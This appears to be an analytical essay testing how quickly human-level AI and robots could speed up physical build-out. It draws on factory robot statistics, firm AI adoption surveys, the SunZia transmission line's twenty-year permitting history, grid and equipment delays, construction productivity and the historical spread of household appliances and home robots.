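Factories have added robots for decades without human-level AI, so the current rate of installation is a baseline for judging any speed-up. About 5 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025, up 11% from 2024. In 2015 they installed 254,000, according to Popa's *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (2026).

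At 9% a year, the number of robots doubles in about eight years, whereas Binder's fully automated economy doubles its output roughly every year. Doubling the number of robots in 2025 would have required factories to install more than eight times as many as they did. The International Federation of Robotics expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7.5% a year from 2025. If installations doubled every year instead, they would reach nearly 10 million in 2029. The federation's members include robot makers, so its forecast is unlikely to be too low.

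Robots are a tiny part of the equipment that firms use, so a doubling in eight years does not by itself pass the ten-year test. In the United States, robots made up 1.1% of business spending on equipment in both 2021 and 2022, according to AEI, a think tank. Factories could own twice as many robots and still do most of their work with the same presses, conveyors and people.

### Which countries and industries buy robots

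| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |
| Italy | 7,800 | −11% |

China installed 59% of the world's new robots and accounted for nearly all the growth in installations. It had installed 295,000 in 2024, according to The Robot Report, so its annual total rose by 59,000 while the world's rose by 61,000. The rest of the world installed just under 250,000 robots in each year.

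Even so, China has few robots for the size of its workforce. The federation's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) put China at 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than Germany or Japan. According to Robotics 24/7's *IFR report*, that figure fell to 166, or one robot for every 60 workers, after China's statistics office updated its employment data. China now ranks 22nd in the world. South Korea has one robot for every eight workers.

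To have as many robots per worker as South Korea, China would need about 15 million robots for its present workforce, up from about 2 million in 2024. The federation expects Chinese demand to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). If installations kept growing at 10% a year, China would need about 15 years to catch up, even if no robot wore out. South Korea makes a lot of cars and electronics, which robots are well suited to making, so the comparison exaggerates what today's machines could do in China. But it suggests that Chinese factories could use several times as many robots without any advance in AI.

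Makers of electronics, cars, and metal and machinery together installed 72% of China's new robots in 2025. Car makers bought 38% more than the year before, and metal and machinery firms 44% more. Popa reports that installations in food and drink fell by 37%, after rising by 86% in 2024, and that those in textiles fell by 92%. These markets are small, so a few large orders can probably cause big swings. Still, robots have spread most in factories that make rigid, nearly identical goods in huge numbers, and are not yet well established where materials are soft or products vary.

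### Few firms, but many workers

Only 1.3% of American firms use robots to make their products or provide their services, according to The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey covering 4.9 million firms. Most of the others have no use for robots because, like dental practices and law offices, they don't do work such as welding. The share among manufacturers is 8.3%.

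The Census Bureau also counts plants, most recently for 2022, when 6.4% of manufacturing plants had robots. Those plants employed a quarter of all manufacturing workers. Robots were in 41% of plants with at least 1,000 workers, compared with 1.6% of those with five or fewer. The average plant with robots had nearly five times as many workers as the average plant without. The contrast is greater in France. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found in *Competing with Robots* that only 598 of 55,390 manufacturing firms adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these firms had a fifth of the sector's jobs.

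Neither share measures how much work robots do. According to the Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment*, the bureau counts a plant as having robots if it runs one, buys one or spends money on robotic equipment. If a plant with 2,000 workers has a single welding arm, all 2,000 count as "exposed" to robots. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) therefore treats exposure as an upper limit on how many workers automation might affect.

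Small firms hold back from buying robots largely because fitting one into a particular workplace is expensive. Besides the arm, the buyer needs a fixture to hold each part, a safety cage and a specialist's time, which is three weeks in The Body Problem's example. A large plant can spread that cost over millions of parts. Among firms that consider robots relevant to their business, about one in five of the smallest and four in five of the largest use them, though the figure for the largest is based on few firms.

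If human-level AI cheaply did the planning and programming that specialists do now, robots might become worthwhile even for a workshop with 30 employees. That would open up a market that robot manufacturers barely reach today.

So far, few factories that bought robots have replaced most of their workers. Half of the firms that adopted robots between 2020 and 2022 said they wanted to automate work that people did, according to the Census Bureau (2025). But most reported no change in their number of workers, and about as many reported an increase (9.5%) as a decrease (8.1%). Acemoglu and colleagues found that French firms that adopted robots hired more people, and that their competitors employed fewer as a result. Robots may therefore spread partly because firms that have them grow, even if their rivals never buy any.

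### How many firms use AI

Far more firms use AI than robots, though they use it mostly in the office. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". About 10% said yes in late 2025, double the share in mid-2024, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. The bureau then began asking about AI "in any business function", which includes marketing and accounting. The share jumped to about 18%, mostly because the question had changed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

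On the new question, 19.8% of firms reported using AI in early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The second-quarter average was just over 21%, according to TechInformed, which cites a government working paper. Large firms are again more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share of firms using AI around the turn of the year at 18%, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. More than half of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 2% of firms said AI had reduced their employment.

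Manufacturing ranks in the lower half of sectors for AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more detailed survey of factories, which found that 22.8% of American plants used AI in 2021, such as cameras that spot defects or software that predicts when a machine will fail. That figure is not comparable with the later ones, because the survey counted plants instead of firms and listed many specific uses that a manager might otherwise forget.

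Plant managers also said what kept them from using AI, or using it sooner. Cost was the most common answer (43%), followed by the lack of any obvious use (28%) and a lack of expertise (12%). Only 1% mentioned uncertainty about regulations or standards. In existing factories, human-level AI would supply the expertise, find many of the uses and lower part of the cost.

### The productivity J-curve

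Plants that adopt AI may at first become less productive. Economists call it a productivity J-curve when measured productivity falls after a firm adopts a new technology and later rises above its old level. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in two sets of Census data. One covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, and the other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012, when hardly any used AI, to 2017 and then 2021. The results are preliminary and concern AI from before ChatGPT.

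The researchers combined each plant's uses of AI into an index. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher were 1.3% less productive than otherwise similar plants. This comparison could mislead if, for example, struggling plants are more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers also compared plants by whether their managers reported a lack of AI expertise. Plants whose managers did not report this used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and produced about 6% less per worker than plants whose managers did. If AI caused that whole difference, using one standard deviation more AI would cut output per worker by more than half. The same method gives a 44% loss in total factor productivity, which also accounts for machinery.

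The 44% estimate deserves little weight because it comes from magnifying a small difference about twelvefold, which also magnifies the effect of any other cause of that difference. For instance, managers who say they lack AI expertise may have looked into AI more closely than others, and may run better plants anyway. McElheran and colleagues tested for such problems and found no sign of them, but they stress that the estimate applies only to plants whose choice depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the total.

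Following the same firms over time gives a more believable result. Between 2012 and 2017, firms became about 2% less productive for each standard deviation of AI use in 2017. Over the next four years, the firms that had adopted more AI grew faster than others, by 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in sales and 0.3% in sales per worker. These gains are much smaller than the earlier loss. The growth estimates also leave out firms that closed, and McElheran and colleagues say they are probably too favourable. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the J-curve's initial fall than for its later rise.

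Several things seem to cause the fall. "AI isn't plug-and-play," as McElheran put it in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. An AI that controls a production line may have to try many settings before it finds better ones, and the bad settings waste output. Managers may also keep the old line running as a backup. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people, which suggests that they were rearranging their work.

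Plants at least 25 years old had the largest losses and account for most of the total. Many had dropped management practices that had worked well for them, such as reviewing performance figures with workers on the shop floor. The researchers estimate that dropping these practices explains about half of the older plants' losses. Similar practices had made the Indian weaving mills more productive. Losses were smaller in plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, and in firms trying to enter new markets.

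A J-curve need not last long at a single plant. If a factory loses 10% of its output for a year and then produces 5% more than before, it makes up the loss in another two years. But if most factories converted at about the same time, total output could dip just when investors wanted more machines. An expanding economy would also build many new factories, which would avoid much of this disruption because they have no old routines to change.

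Human-level AI could make the fall smaller. It could test many settings in a simulation before changing the production line, and it could ask experienced workers what they know before anyone discards their methods. The older plants struggled partly because managers gave up useful practices, which a competent adviser might have prevented.

### Factories that run almost without people

News reports often present China's "dark factories", plants so automated that they could run with the lights off, as proof that the transformation of factories has already begun. One well-known example is a smartphone plant that the electronics firm Xiaomi opened in Beijing in 2024. Xiaomi says the plant can make 10 million phones a year, running around the clock with its key processes fully automated. Because that claim covers only key processes, people may still repair machines, deal with faults and prepare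 the lines for each new model. The plant came about four years after Xiaomi presented a smaller version, designed to make about a million phones a year, in 2020.

Such factories are older than today's AI. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, in a plant that can run unattended for weeks. Fanuc knows its robots better than any customer could and makes them from standard parts, as Xiaomi does with phones. The Fanuc and Xiaomi plants show that conventional automation can replace nearly all the workers on a line if the product is rigid, hardly varies, and is made in large enough numbers to pay for the engineering. They are weaker evidence that it could do the same in factories that make furniture to order or change products every week.

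Dark factories must also be rare. If factories with thousands of robots and only a handful of workers made up much of Chinese industry, the country would have far more than one robot for every 60 manufacturing workers. The engineering cost for each product confines dark factories to goods sold in the millions. Human-level AI might make them common by cutting that cost.

### Signs of a speed-up since 2025

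AI improved sharply in 2025 and 2026, but robot statistics show no clear acceleration. Installations grew by only 0.1% in 2024 and by 11% in 2025, an average of about 5.5% a year, compared with 9% a year over the decade since 2015. The total number of robots grew by 8.9% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics says AI is already making robots more capable and cheaper to set up, but it forecasts growth no faster than in the past.

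The best hint of a change is that China's production of industrial robots, by its own broader count, rose 29% in the first nine months of 2026. If Chinese buyers installed most of these robots, the federation's forecast of 9% growth worldwide in 2026 will prove much too low. But some of the extra robots may have gone abroad or into warehouses.

Firms' use of AI is growing faster than their use of robots, but firms don't expect a sudden jump in AI use. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau. Such forecasts have been accurate lately. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms said they would be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and just over 21% were. But firms can't foresee what AI will be able to do next year, and in 2023 they overestimated how fast they would adopt it.

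These figures are too early to show much, if any, effect of the newest AI on factories. The federation's count ends in December 2025, before the strongest models appeared, and buyers would have ordered many of that year's robots months before installation. The American counts of plants with robots stop at 2022. A count of robots also doesn't measure improvements in what each one does. If better software let the 5 million existing robots handle twice as many kinds of part, factories could automate more work without increasing the count.

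Steady growth of 9% a year before human-level AI is consistent with Binder, but it shows how far factories would have to depart from their current trend. An early sign of such a change would be lasting growth in robot sales to food plants, textile mills and small workshops, most of which have so far gone without robots because of the cost of fitting each one to its task.

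## What sets the length of infrastructure projects

A factory owner can usually put a robot on a production line without asking anyone outside the firm. But a power line has to cross other people's land, and a new railway or block of flats changes a place where others already live, so the builders need permission from many people before they start. They then have to do most of the work outdoors, on a different site each time.

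### Twenty years for one power line

SunZia is a 550-mile power line that carries electricity from 916 wind turbines in New Mexico to Arizona. Heatmap's *The Long, Strange Success Story of America’s Biggest Clean Energy Project* traces it to the summer of 2006, when utilities, developers and officials agreed that the region needed a new line. The developers hoped to open the first phase by 2013, but the project became fully operational only in June 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades* (2026).

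The lead developer, Southwest Power Group, applied in June 2008 to the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land. The bureau spent five years comparing routes. Near Tucson, one option crossed the land of the Tohono O'odham Nation, which refused permission. Another passed close to poor, mostly Latino neighbourhoods. The bureau chose a third, through the San Pedro Valley, a largely unspoilt stretch of desert with many Native American sites.

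About a month after the bureau published its final study in June 2013, the Pentagon protested that the line would pass too close to a missile range in New Mexico. The Pentagon had accepted the route, with changes, in 2011 but changed its mind in 2012, according to *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich’s Work to Deliver on the Promise*, from the senator's office. The developers agreed to bury five miles of the line, and the government approved it in January 2015. All this happened even though the Obama administration had picked the project for faster review.

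New Mexico's utility regulator then rejected the line in 2018 because the developers hadn't said precisely enough where it would run. Birdwatchers also feared that sandhill cranes would fly into the wires. Progress resumed when another company, Pattern Energy, joined the project and negotiated with conservation groups. It paid researchers to study where the cranes flew, bought a farm as habitat for them and proposed a new route that also avoided the missile range. The new route needed a second federal review, which lasted from March 2020 to May 2023, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Record of Decision* (2023).

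The table divides the 20 years into stages. The third column shows how long each stage would have taken if AI had produced every study, application and design instantly. Each federal review still includes three months for public comment, which is how long the bureau allowed in 2022. The last column shows the times if robots had also halved the time for construction and testing.

| Stage | Actual years | Instant paperwork | Instant paperwork and faster construction |
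|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, from mid-2006 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| First federal study, from June 2008 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dispute with the Pentagon, from June 2013 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| State permits and a new developer, from January 2015 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second federal review, from March 2020 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Last steps before construction, from May 2023 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Construction and testing, from September 2023 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
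| Total | 19.9 | 12.4 | 11.0 |

Instant paperwork would have saved about seven and a half years, and faster construction would have saved only 1.4 years more. The first figure is a high estimate because it counts nearly all of both reviews as paperwork, when officials spent part of that time arguing with each other.

AI might also have shortened the five years between the two reviews by giving New Mexico's regulator a precise route straight away. If it had saved all five years, the project would have taken about seven years, or six with robots. But researchers still had to watch the cranes, and part of the final route runs beside another power line that didn't exist in 2008. Pattern won over the conservation groups partly by spending money on land and water for the birds. AI could have suggested this, but the company would still have had to pay for it.

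If everyone had agreed to the SunZia line at once, planning and construction would have taken 4.7 years, or 3.3 with robots. Disagreement delayed the project by more than the 1.4 years that robots could have saved.

The table has no rows for equipment orders and lawsuits because they overlapped with other stages. Hitachi Energy (2023) was already designing the converter stations at the two ends of the line in the month the project received its final federal approval. Two tribes and two conservation groups sued over the San Pedro Valley in January 2024, after construction had begun, but a judge refused to halt the work (Fortune, 2024). An appeals court revived the case in 2025 (Bryan, *Appeals court revives challenge to 10B SunZia energy transmission project*), but the builders finished the line.

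Parent, Symank and Bond (2025), three engineers who worked on the project or its wind farm, divide the time differently in *SunZia Wind and Transmission project brings sustainable power to Southwest US*. They count 17 years of development and permitting and six years of design and construction, including only two years of work in the field. Those phases overlap, so they add up to more than 20 years.

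### How long environmental reviews take

Most projects get through environmental review faster than SunZia did. The National Environmental Policy Act requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of projects that they approve, fund or allow on federal land. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) examined about 32,000 such reviews related to energy. In 91% of them, the agency used the simplest procedure, which takes days or weeks. But many of these cases were research grants or minor administrative decisions, so the figure is weak evidence that a large power station would be reviewed quickly.

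An environmental impact statement, the most thorough kind of review, took a median of 2.75 years for low-carbon energy projects and 1.75 years for solar ones. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for all statements agencies finished in 2024, not counting the wait for a decision afterwards. Most solar farms avoid the process, since about 95% of solar capacity is on private land.

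Agencies can save time by reusing earlier work. Statements that built on an existing study of a wider plan or area took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The samples are small, and the 593 days exclude the time spent on the earlier study. But AI could plausibly give every project a similar head start by finding and adapting relevant work from thousands of old reviews.

Government orders have already sped up some decisions. *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* (Soraghan, 2026) reports that the Interior Department now aims to finish impact statements within 28 days. After staff completed their environmental documents, federal regulators took 102 days to approve a gas pipeline in 2025, down from 178 under President Biden. Officials also carry out reviews at the same time instead of one after another. For example, two agencies often study a project's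 effects on salmon because the fish live in both rivers and the sea. Doing both studies together saved one project eight months, according to a former permitting official.

None of these time savings needed better AI. Some came from skipping steps such as public comment, which could cause trouble later if a court finds that the agency missed something. Officials who can approve a pipeline in weeks can also refuse projects that quickly, and the same administration has used its powers to block wind farms.

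AI's own effect on permitting is much harder to find. Zapatka and Landau's data come from PermitAI, a government laboratory's project to speed up permitting with AI. The project has made more than 120,000 documents searchable by computer, but Zapatka and Landau don't measure whether AI has shortened any reviews. They cite research showing that finance, agency staffing, supply chains and local opposition also cause delays. Human-level AI would help most with staffing, but it would also help opponents, who could file longer and better-argued objections.

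### Waiting to join the grid

A new power plant also needs a connection to the grid. The grid operator has to work out whether the plant would overload existing lines, what upgrades would prevent this and who should pay for them. If one developer withdraws, the operator may have to redo the calculations for others.

In 2025 developers typically waited well over three years from applying for a grid connection to signing an agreement, and more than five years from applying to starting operation, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures published in July 2026. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median time in the queue at 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005.

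The queue held 2,061 gigawatts of proposed projects at the end of 2025. Storage, such as batteries, made up 749 gigawatts of this, leaving about 1,300 gigawatts of generation. That is roughly the capacity of all the power plants now running in the United States. But developers had completed only 13% of the capacity they applied for between 2000 and 2020. At that rate, the present queue would add about 170 gigawatts of generation.

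Human-level AI could do the grid calculations quickly, and many operators already use AI and automation for them. But developers also need land, permits, customers, equipment and loans, and they withdraw over 40% of projects even after signing an agreement. AI could help developers drop bad projects before applying. It would also make applying cheaper, which might fill the queue with speculative projects unless operators charged more for a place.

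The queue has started to shrink. It was down to 1,919 gigawatts by the end of June 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), and waiting times were getting shorter. Federal regulators changed the rules in 2023, and several grid operators made further changes. Berkeley Lab considers it too early to judge how much each reform has helped.

### Transformers and gas turbines

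Developers wait for equipment as well as permission. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in mid-2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer, and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. S&P Global reported the same year that a large gas turbine could take up to seven years to arrive.

A developer can order equipment while waiting for permits, as SunZia's did, so the two delays can overlap. But if AI made permits much faster, the wait for equipment would limit how quickly projects could be finished. Even with an instant permit, a gas power station that waited seven years for its turbine would produce no electricity for most of a decade.

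Manufacturers could shorten the wait by building more factories. They have been cautious, partly because demand for gas turbines collapsed in the early 2000s after a boom. Human-level AI could help them expand, and robots might eventually do some of the transformer winding that skilled workers now do by hand. A large order book would also encourage them to invest. But they would have to commit before they could be certain of the boom, an uncertainty that the planner in Binder's model doesn't face.

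### Why building got less efficient

Once builders have permission and equipment, they work less efficiently than they used to. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per construction worker fell by more than 30% between 1970 and 2020, while productivity in the whole economy roughly doubled.

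Bad statistics could produce such a fall if they left out improvements in building quality. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore counted homes built per worker, and found that this had at best stagnated for decades. Builders also got less finished construction out of a given amount of materials.

In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) tested whether land-use rules were a cause of the stagnation. The number of homes built per worker rose quickly from 1940 to 1970 and then fell, just as local rules were becoming stricter. They argue that such rules keep projects small, which keeps building firms small. A firm that builds five houses at a time can't spread the cost of new machinery or methods over thousands of homes.

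The evidence fits this account. Small builders produce fewer homes per worker than large ones, and firms are especially small and unproductive where rules are strict. The rules may not be the cause, because places with strict rules also tend to have expensive land and awkward sites. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that American home builders would be about 60% more productive if their firms were as large as those in manufacturing, assuming that half of the link between size and productivity is causal.

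If local rules continued to keep projects small, builders would also get less out of robots. A machine that lays bricks or fits pipes can work for months on an estate of a thousand houses, but on scattered plots its owner has to keep moving it and setting it up again. Human-level AI would reduce the cost of planning each site, but not the cost of transporting the machine there.

### What made the fast projects fast

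China added about 277 gigawatts of solar power in 2024. In May 2025 alone it added about 93 gigawatts, because developers rushed to finish before less favourable price rules took effect on 1 June. The workers and panels were evidently available, and a financial deadline was enough to bring the work forward. Solar farms are also quick to build because they consist of many identical panels that crews can install at the same time.

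Chinese railways show how quickly a determined government can complete a harder task. Builders finished the 1,318 km high-speed line between Beijing and Shanghai in a little over three years, from April 2008 to June 2011. The state provided the money, obtained the land and used standard designs, and more than 100,000 people worked on the line. Californians voted to fund a high-speed railway in November 2008, and it still carries no passengers. This comparison slightly overstates China's speed, because officials had argued about the Beijing–Shanghai line since the early 1990s.

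AI data centres show that American companies can build quickly too. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days to get its first Colossus data centre running in Memphis in 2024. It moved into an empty factory, so it avoided much of the usual construction. To avoid waiting for a larger grid connection, it brought in gas turbines on trailers. County officials treated the turbines as temporary machines that didn't yet need an air permit, and granted a permit for some of them only in July 2025.

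Money and permission mattered in all three cases, and the railway also needed an enormous workforce. Greater intelligence explains little of the difference in speed, since American engineers know how to build solar farms and railways. People achieved these speeds without human-level AI, so the physical work needn't take decades. AI could make such speeds more common by attracting money, because it would make new power stations and data centres more profitable. It's less clear that AI would make permission easier to get.

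### Would politics hold back the build-out?

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that growth today isn't limited by a lack of intelligence. His example is clean water in the cities of poor countries. Engineers already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want their streets dug up and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs profit from reselling water. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

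SunZia's history supports his argument, since most of its delay came from conflicts between people who wanted different things. But some of the obstacles he describes depend on cost. If robots made and laid pipes cheaply, residents would pay less and the finance minister would find the money more easily. Faster digging would also disrupt shops less. These changes could win over some opponents, but the workers would have even more reason to object, and the gangs would lose just as much as before.

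Binder replies that the build-out would move to places that allowed it. If the United States refused robots and China accepted them, two years of yearly doubling would give China four times its original output.

This argument is persuasive for a robot factory or a data centre, which can go almost anywhere with land and power. It is less persuasive for a power line, because the developer needs every state, county and landowner on the route to agree. The SunZia line had to reach Arizona, so its developer couldn't move it to a more welcoming state. A railway between two cities is also tied to particular places, as is housing for people who need to live near their jobs.

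Competition hasn't worked well within American construction either. Goolsbee and Syverson found that states with more productive builders didn't later win a larger share of the country's construction. It's hard to put up a building where construction is cheapest and then move it to the customer, and customers often can't move to the cheaper place.

Governments that welcome building can also change their minds. The operator of the main Texas grid signed connection agreements for more than 30 gigawatts of power plants and storage in 2025, a record for the state. Yet in August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. The pause may not last, and developers can look elsewhere in the meantime, as Binder would expect. But moving takes time, and it is expensive for a company that has already bought land and ordered transformers.

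Governments and communities that oppose a project can sometimes be persuaded with a share of the profits. In 2020 Pattern made a deal with a New Mexico state agency that gave the state some of the benefits of owning SunZia and exempted the line from part of the state's permitting process. If a robot economy were as profitable as Binder expects, developers could afford far more generous offers. They would find it easier to compensate a town for the sight of pylons than the Tohono O'odham for building in a valley the tribe regards as sacred.

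Companies can also build power stations beside their factories, which avoids the need for a long power line and may avoid the need for a grid connection. They still need turbines or solar panels and a local permit. Electricity output could then double in places that allow such building, without changes to most of the country's power lines.

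## How fast homes take up new equipment

A household can buy a robot without permission from officials or neighbours, so most of what delayed SunZia doesn't apply to homes. But the United States alone had 111 million households in 2005, and each household decides separately what to buy and when.

### From washing machines to smartphones

The table shows the percentage of American homes with each kind of equipment. The 1920 figures count families and come from econlife's *technology and the gender gap* (2014). The later figures count households and come from a federal government table, *Households With Selected Appliances and Types of Main Heating Fuel*.

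| Equipment | 1920 | 1978 | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical refrigerator | 1 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Washing machine | 8 | 74 | 76 | 83 |
| Dishwasher | – | 35 | 45 | 58 |
| Microwave oven | – | 8 | 79 | 88 |
| Personal computer | – | – | 16 | 68 |

More homes had a washing machine than a refrigerator in 1920, but by 1978 every home had a refrigerator and a quarter still lacked a washing machine. The share of homes with a dishwasher rose only 23 percentage points in 27 years. On an S-shaped curve, a technology spreading at that pace would take more than a century to go from 10% to 90% of homes. Microwave ovens went from 14% of homes in 1980 to 61% in 1987, and at that pace the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 14 years. Smartphones spread about as fast. Roughly three-quarters of American adults had one in 2017, ten years after Apple launched the iPhone.

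Home humanoids would start from a much lower base than microwaves had in 1978. If one American home in 1,000 had a humanoid and ownership then grew at the microwave's pace, half of homes would have one about 21 years later.

### Why some devices took half a century

A lack of wiring delayed the spread of early electric appliances. Only 35% of American families had electric lighting in 1920, so most of the others couldn't have plugged in a washing machine. Nearly half of families already kept food cold with blocks of ice, which made a mechanical refrigerator less urgent.

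Uptake also depends on plumbing and space. A dishwasher needs a water pipe, a drain and usually a gap between the kitchen cupboards, while a microwave needs a socket and some worktop space. People also have to want the device. Microwaves were in 96% of American homes by 2015–16, and only 1.4% of them went unused in a typical week, according to The Day's *Dishwashers often go unused, survey finds*.

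High prices and limited credit slowed British households' adoption of appliances for decades. Scott and Pavlisa (2025) report in *Labor-Saving Durables, Women's Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy* that in early 1951 an electric refrigerator cost about nine weeks' wages for a male manual worker, and a washing machine five and a half. Governments made appliances even harder to afford by raising sales taxes and restricting credit whenever they wanted to cool the economy. Ownership rose much faster in the 1970s, when governments cut the taxes and women's pay increased.

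In a 1953 survey, 24% of those who owned their home outright had a refrigerator, compared with 3% of those in council or rent-free housing. Income explains only part of this difference. Homeowners also tended to live in newer houses with bigger kitchens.

Adoption also depended on who in the family would benefit. Washing machines mainly saved the wife's time, but the husband usually earned most of the money. Scott and Pavlisa find that an extra pound of the wife's earnings went with about twice as large an increase in the chance of owning a washing machine or refrigerator as an extra pound of the husband's.

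A home robot needs little more than a socket and some floor space, so it should be as easy to install as a microwave. But the American company 1X charges $20,000 for its humanoid, NEO, which is half a year's pay for the manual worker on $40,000 in Forethought's calculation. Measured in weeks of wages, that is nearly three times the price of the British refrigerator.

### Entertainment before housework

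In *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, Bowden and Offer (1994) found that appliances for housework had spread more slowly than those for entertainment in the United States and Britain since the 1920s. They argue that radio and television met a stronger need, improved quickly and appealed to the whole family.

International figures from the early 1990s fit this pattern. In each of the 11 countries covered by Infoplease's *Percent of Households Owning Selected Appliances*, at least 93% of homes had a television, while the share with a microwave ranged from 6% to 84%. Televisions had been on sale for longer, which could explain much of that gap. But in one country only 29% of homes had a vacuum cleaner, an older invention than television.

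This should make us cautious about the popular claim that each new technology spreads faster than the last. DataHub's *Technology Adoption Rates in the United States* makes that claim about the telephone, radio, television, computer, internet, mobile phone and smartphone, all of which carry information or entertainment and do no physical housework. American homes took up computers faster than dishwashers, and by 2005 more homes had a computer than a dishwasher.

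### Did appliances reduce housework?

Appliances saved much less time than one might expect. Scott and Pavlisa cite research by Joann Vanek, who found that American women without paid jobs did as much housework around 1970 as in the 1930s. Married women without jobs spent 55 hours a week on it, and those with jobs spent 26. Other researchers found much larger reductions when they counted only cooking, laundry and cleaning, not shopping or childcare.

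The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1985) offers two explanations: machines mainly replaced work that men, children and servants used to do, and standards of cleanliness rose. The number of household servants per thousand Americans fell from 99 in 1900 to 58 in 1920, according to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*. A middle-class woman with a vacuum cleaner was often doing a job she had previously paid a maid to do. In Britain, middle-class women's housework increased between the 1930s and 1960s for the same reason, while working-class women's began to fall in the 1960s.

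Most of these studies compare one decade with another, so they can't separate the effect of appliances from everything else that changed. *Appliances and their impact* analyses a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both how people spent their time and which appliances they owned. It concludes that appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid work and sometimes increased it. This evidence is more direct, but families with a lot of laundry may be more likely to buy a dryer, which would hide some of the time the dryer saves.

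A washing machine still needs someone to load it and to hang up and fold the clothes. A robot that did all of this would save far more of a person's time, even if the family then washed its sheets more often. The history is therefore weak evidence that robots would save no time, but it suggests that a robot that does only part of a chore will disappoint its owners.

### How long the old equipment lasts

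Suppose that from tomorrow, shops sold only a new kind of washing machine that also dried and folded clothes. If machines last 15 years and the existing ones are evenly spread in age, one-fifteenth of them would wear out each year. Half of all machines would be the new kind after seven and a half years, and two-thirds after ten.

This is generous, because it assumes every buyer chooses the new kind from the first day. Machines also don't all last equally long. If one in 15 broke down each year regardless of age, replacing half of them would take ten years. But people may scrap a working machine early if the new one is much better.

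If households replace equipment only when it wears out, and the equipment's ages are evenly spread, half of it can be replaced within ten years only if it lasts 20 years or less. If boilers lasted 30 years, for example, only a third would be new after ten.

Many households replace an old heating system with another of the same type. According to federal figures, about 15 million American homes heated mainly with oil in 1978, and nearly 8 million still did in 2005. More than half of the drop came in the first four years, when oil prices soared. A big enough saving can make households switch quickly, but many that didn't switch in those years kept oil for decades.

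Houses themselves change much more slowly. If houses lasted 100 years, builders would replace a tenth of them in a decade. Population growth also adds homes. The number of American households grew by about 1.4% a year between 1978 and 2005. At that rate, if every additional home were of a new kind, such homes would make up about an eighth of the total after ten years. Robots might build houses much faster, but there would need to be more people to house, or owners willing to demolish sound houses.

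A general-purpose robot could avoid this wait by automating housework with the equipment a home already has, such as by loading the old washing machine and pushing the old vacuum cleaner. Similarly, a robot telephone operator could have worked at AT&T's old switchboards.

### Home robots in late 2026

The robots already common in homes do one job each. People buy tens of millions of robot vacuums a year, and Denain and Rivière report that sales of robotic lawn mowers were growing by more than 300% a year. People will clearly buy a robot that does a boring chore. But a robot vacuum has no arms, so making it more intelligent wouldn't let it pick up the socks in its way.

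NEO, one of the first humanoids on sale for homes, is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and runs for about four hours on a charge. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Its maker says it sold more than 10,000, its whole first year of production, within five days of the launch in October 2025 (1X, 2026). "Sold" overstates the buyers' commitment, since SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* explains that customers can reserve one with a refundable $200 deposit.

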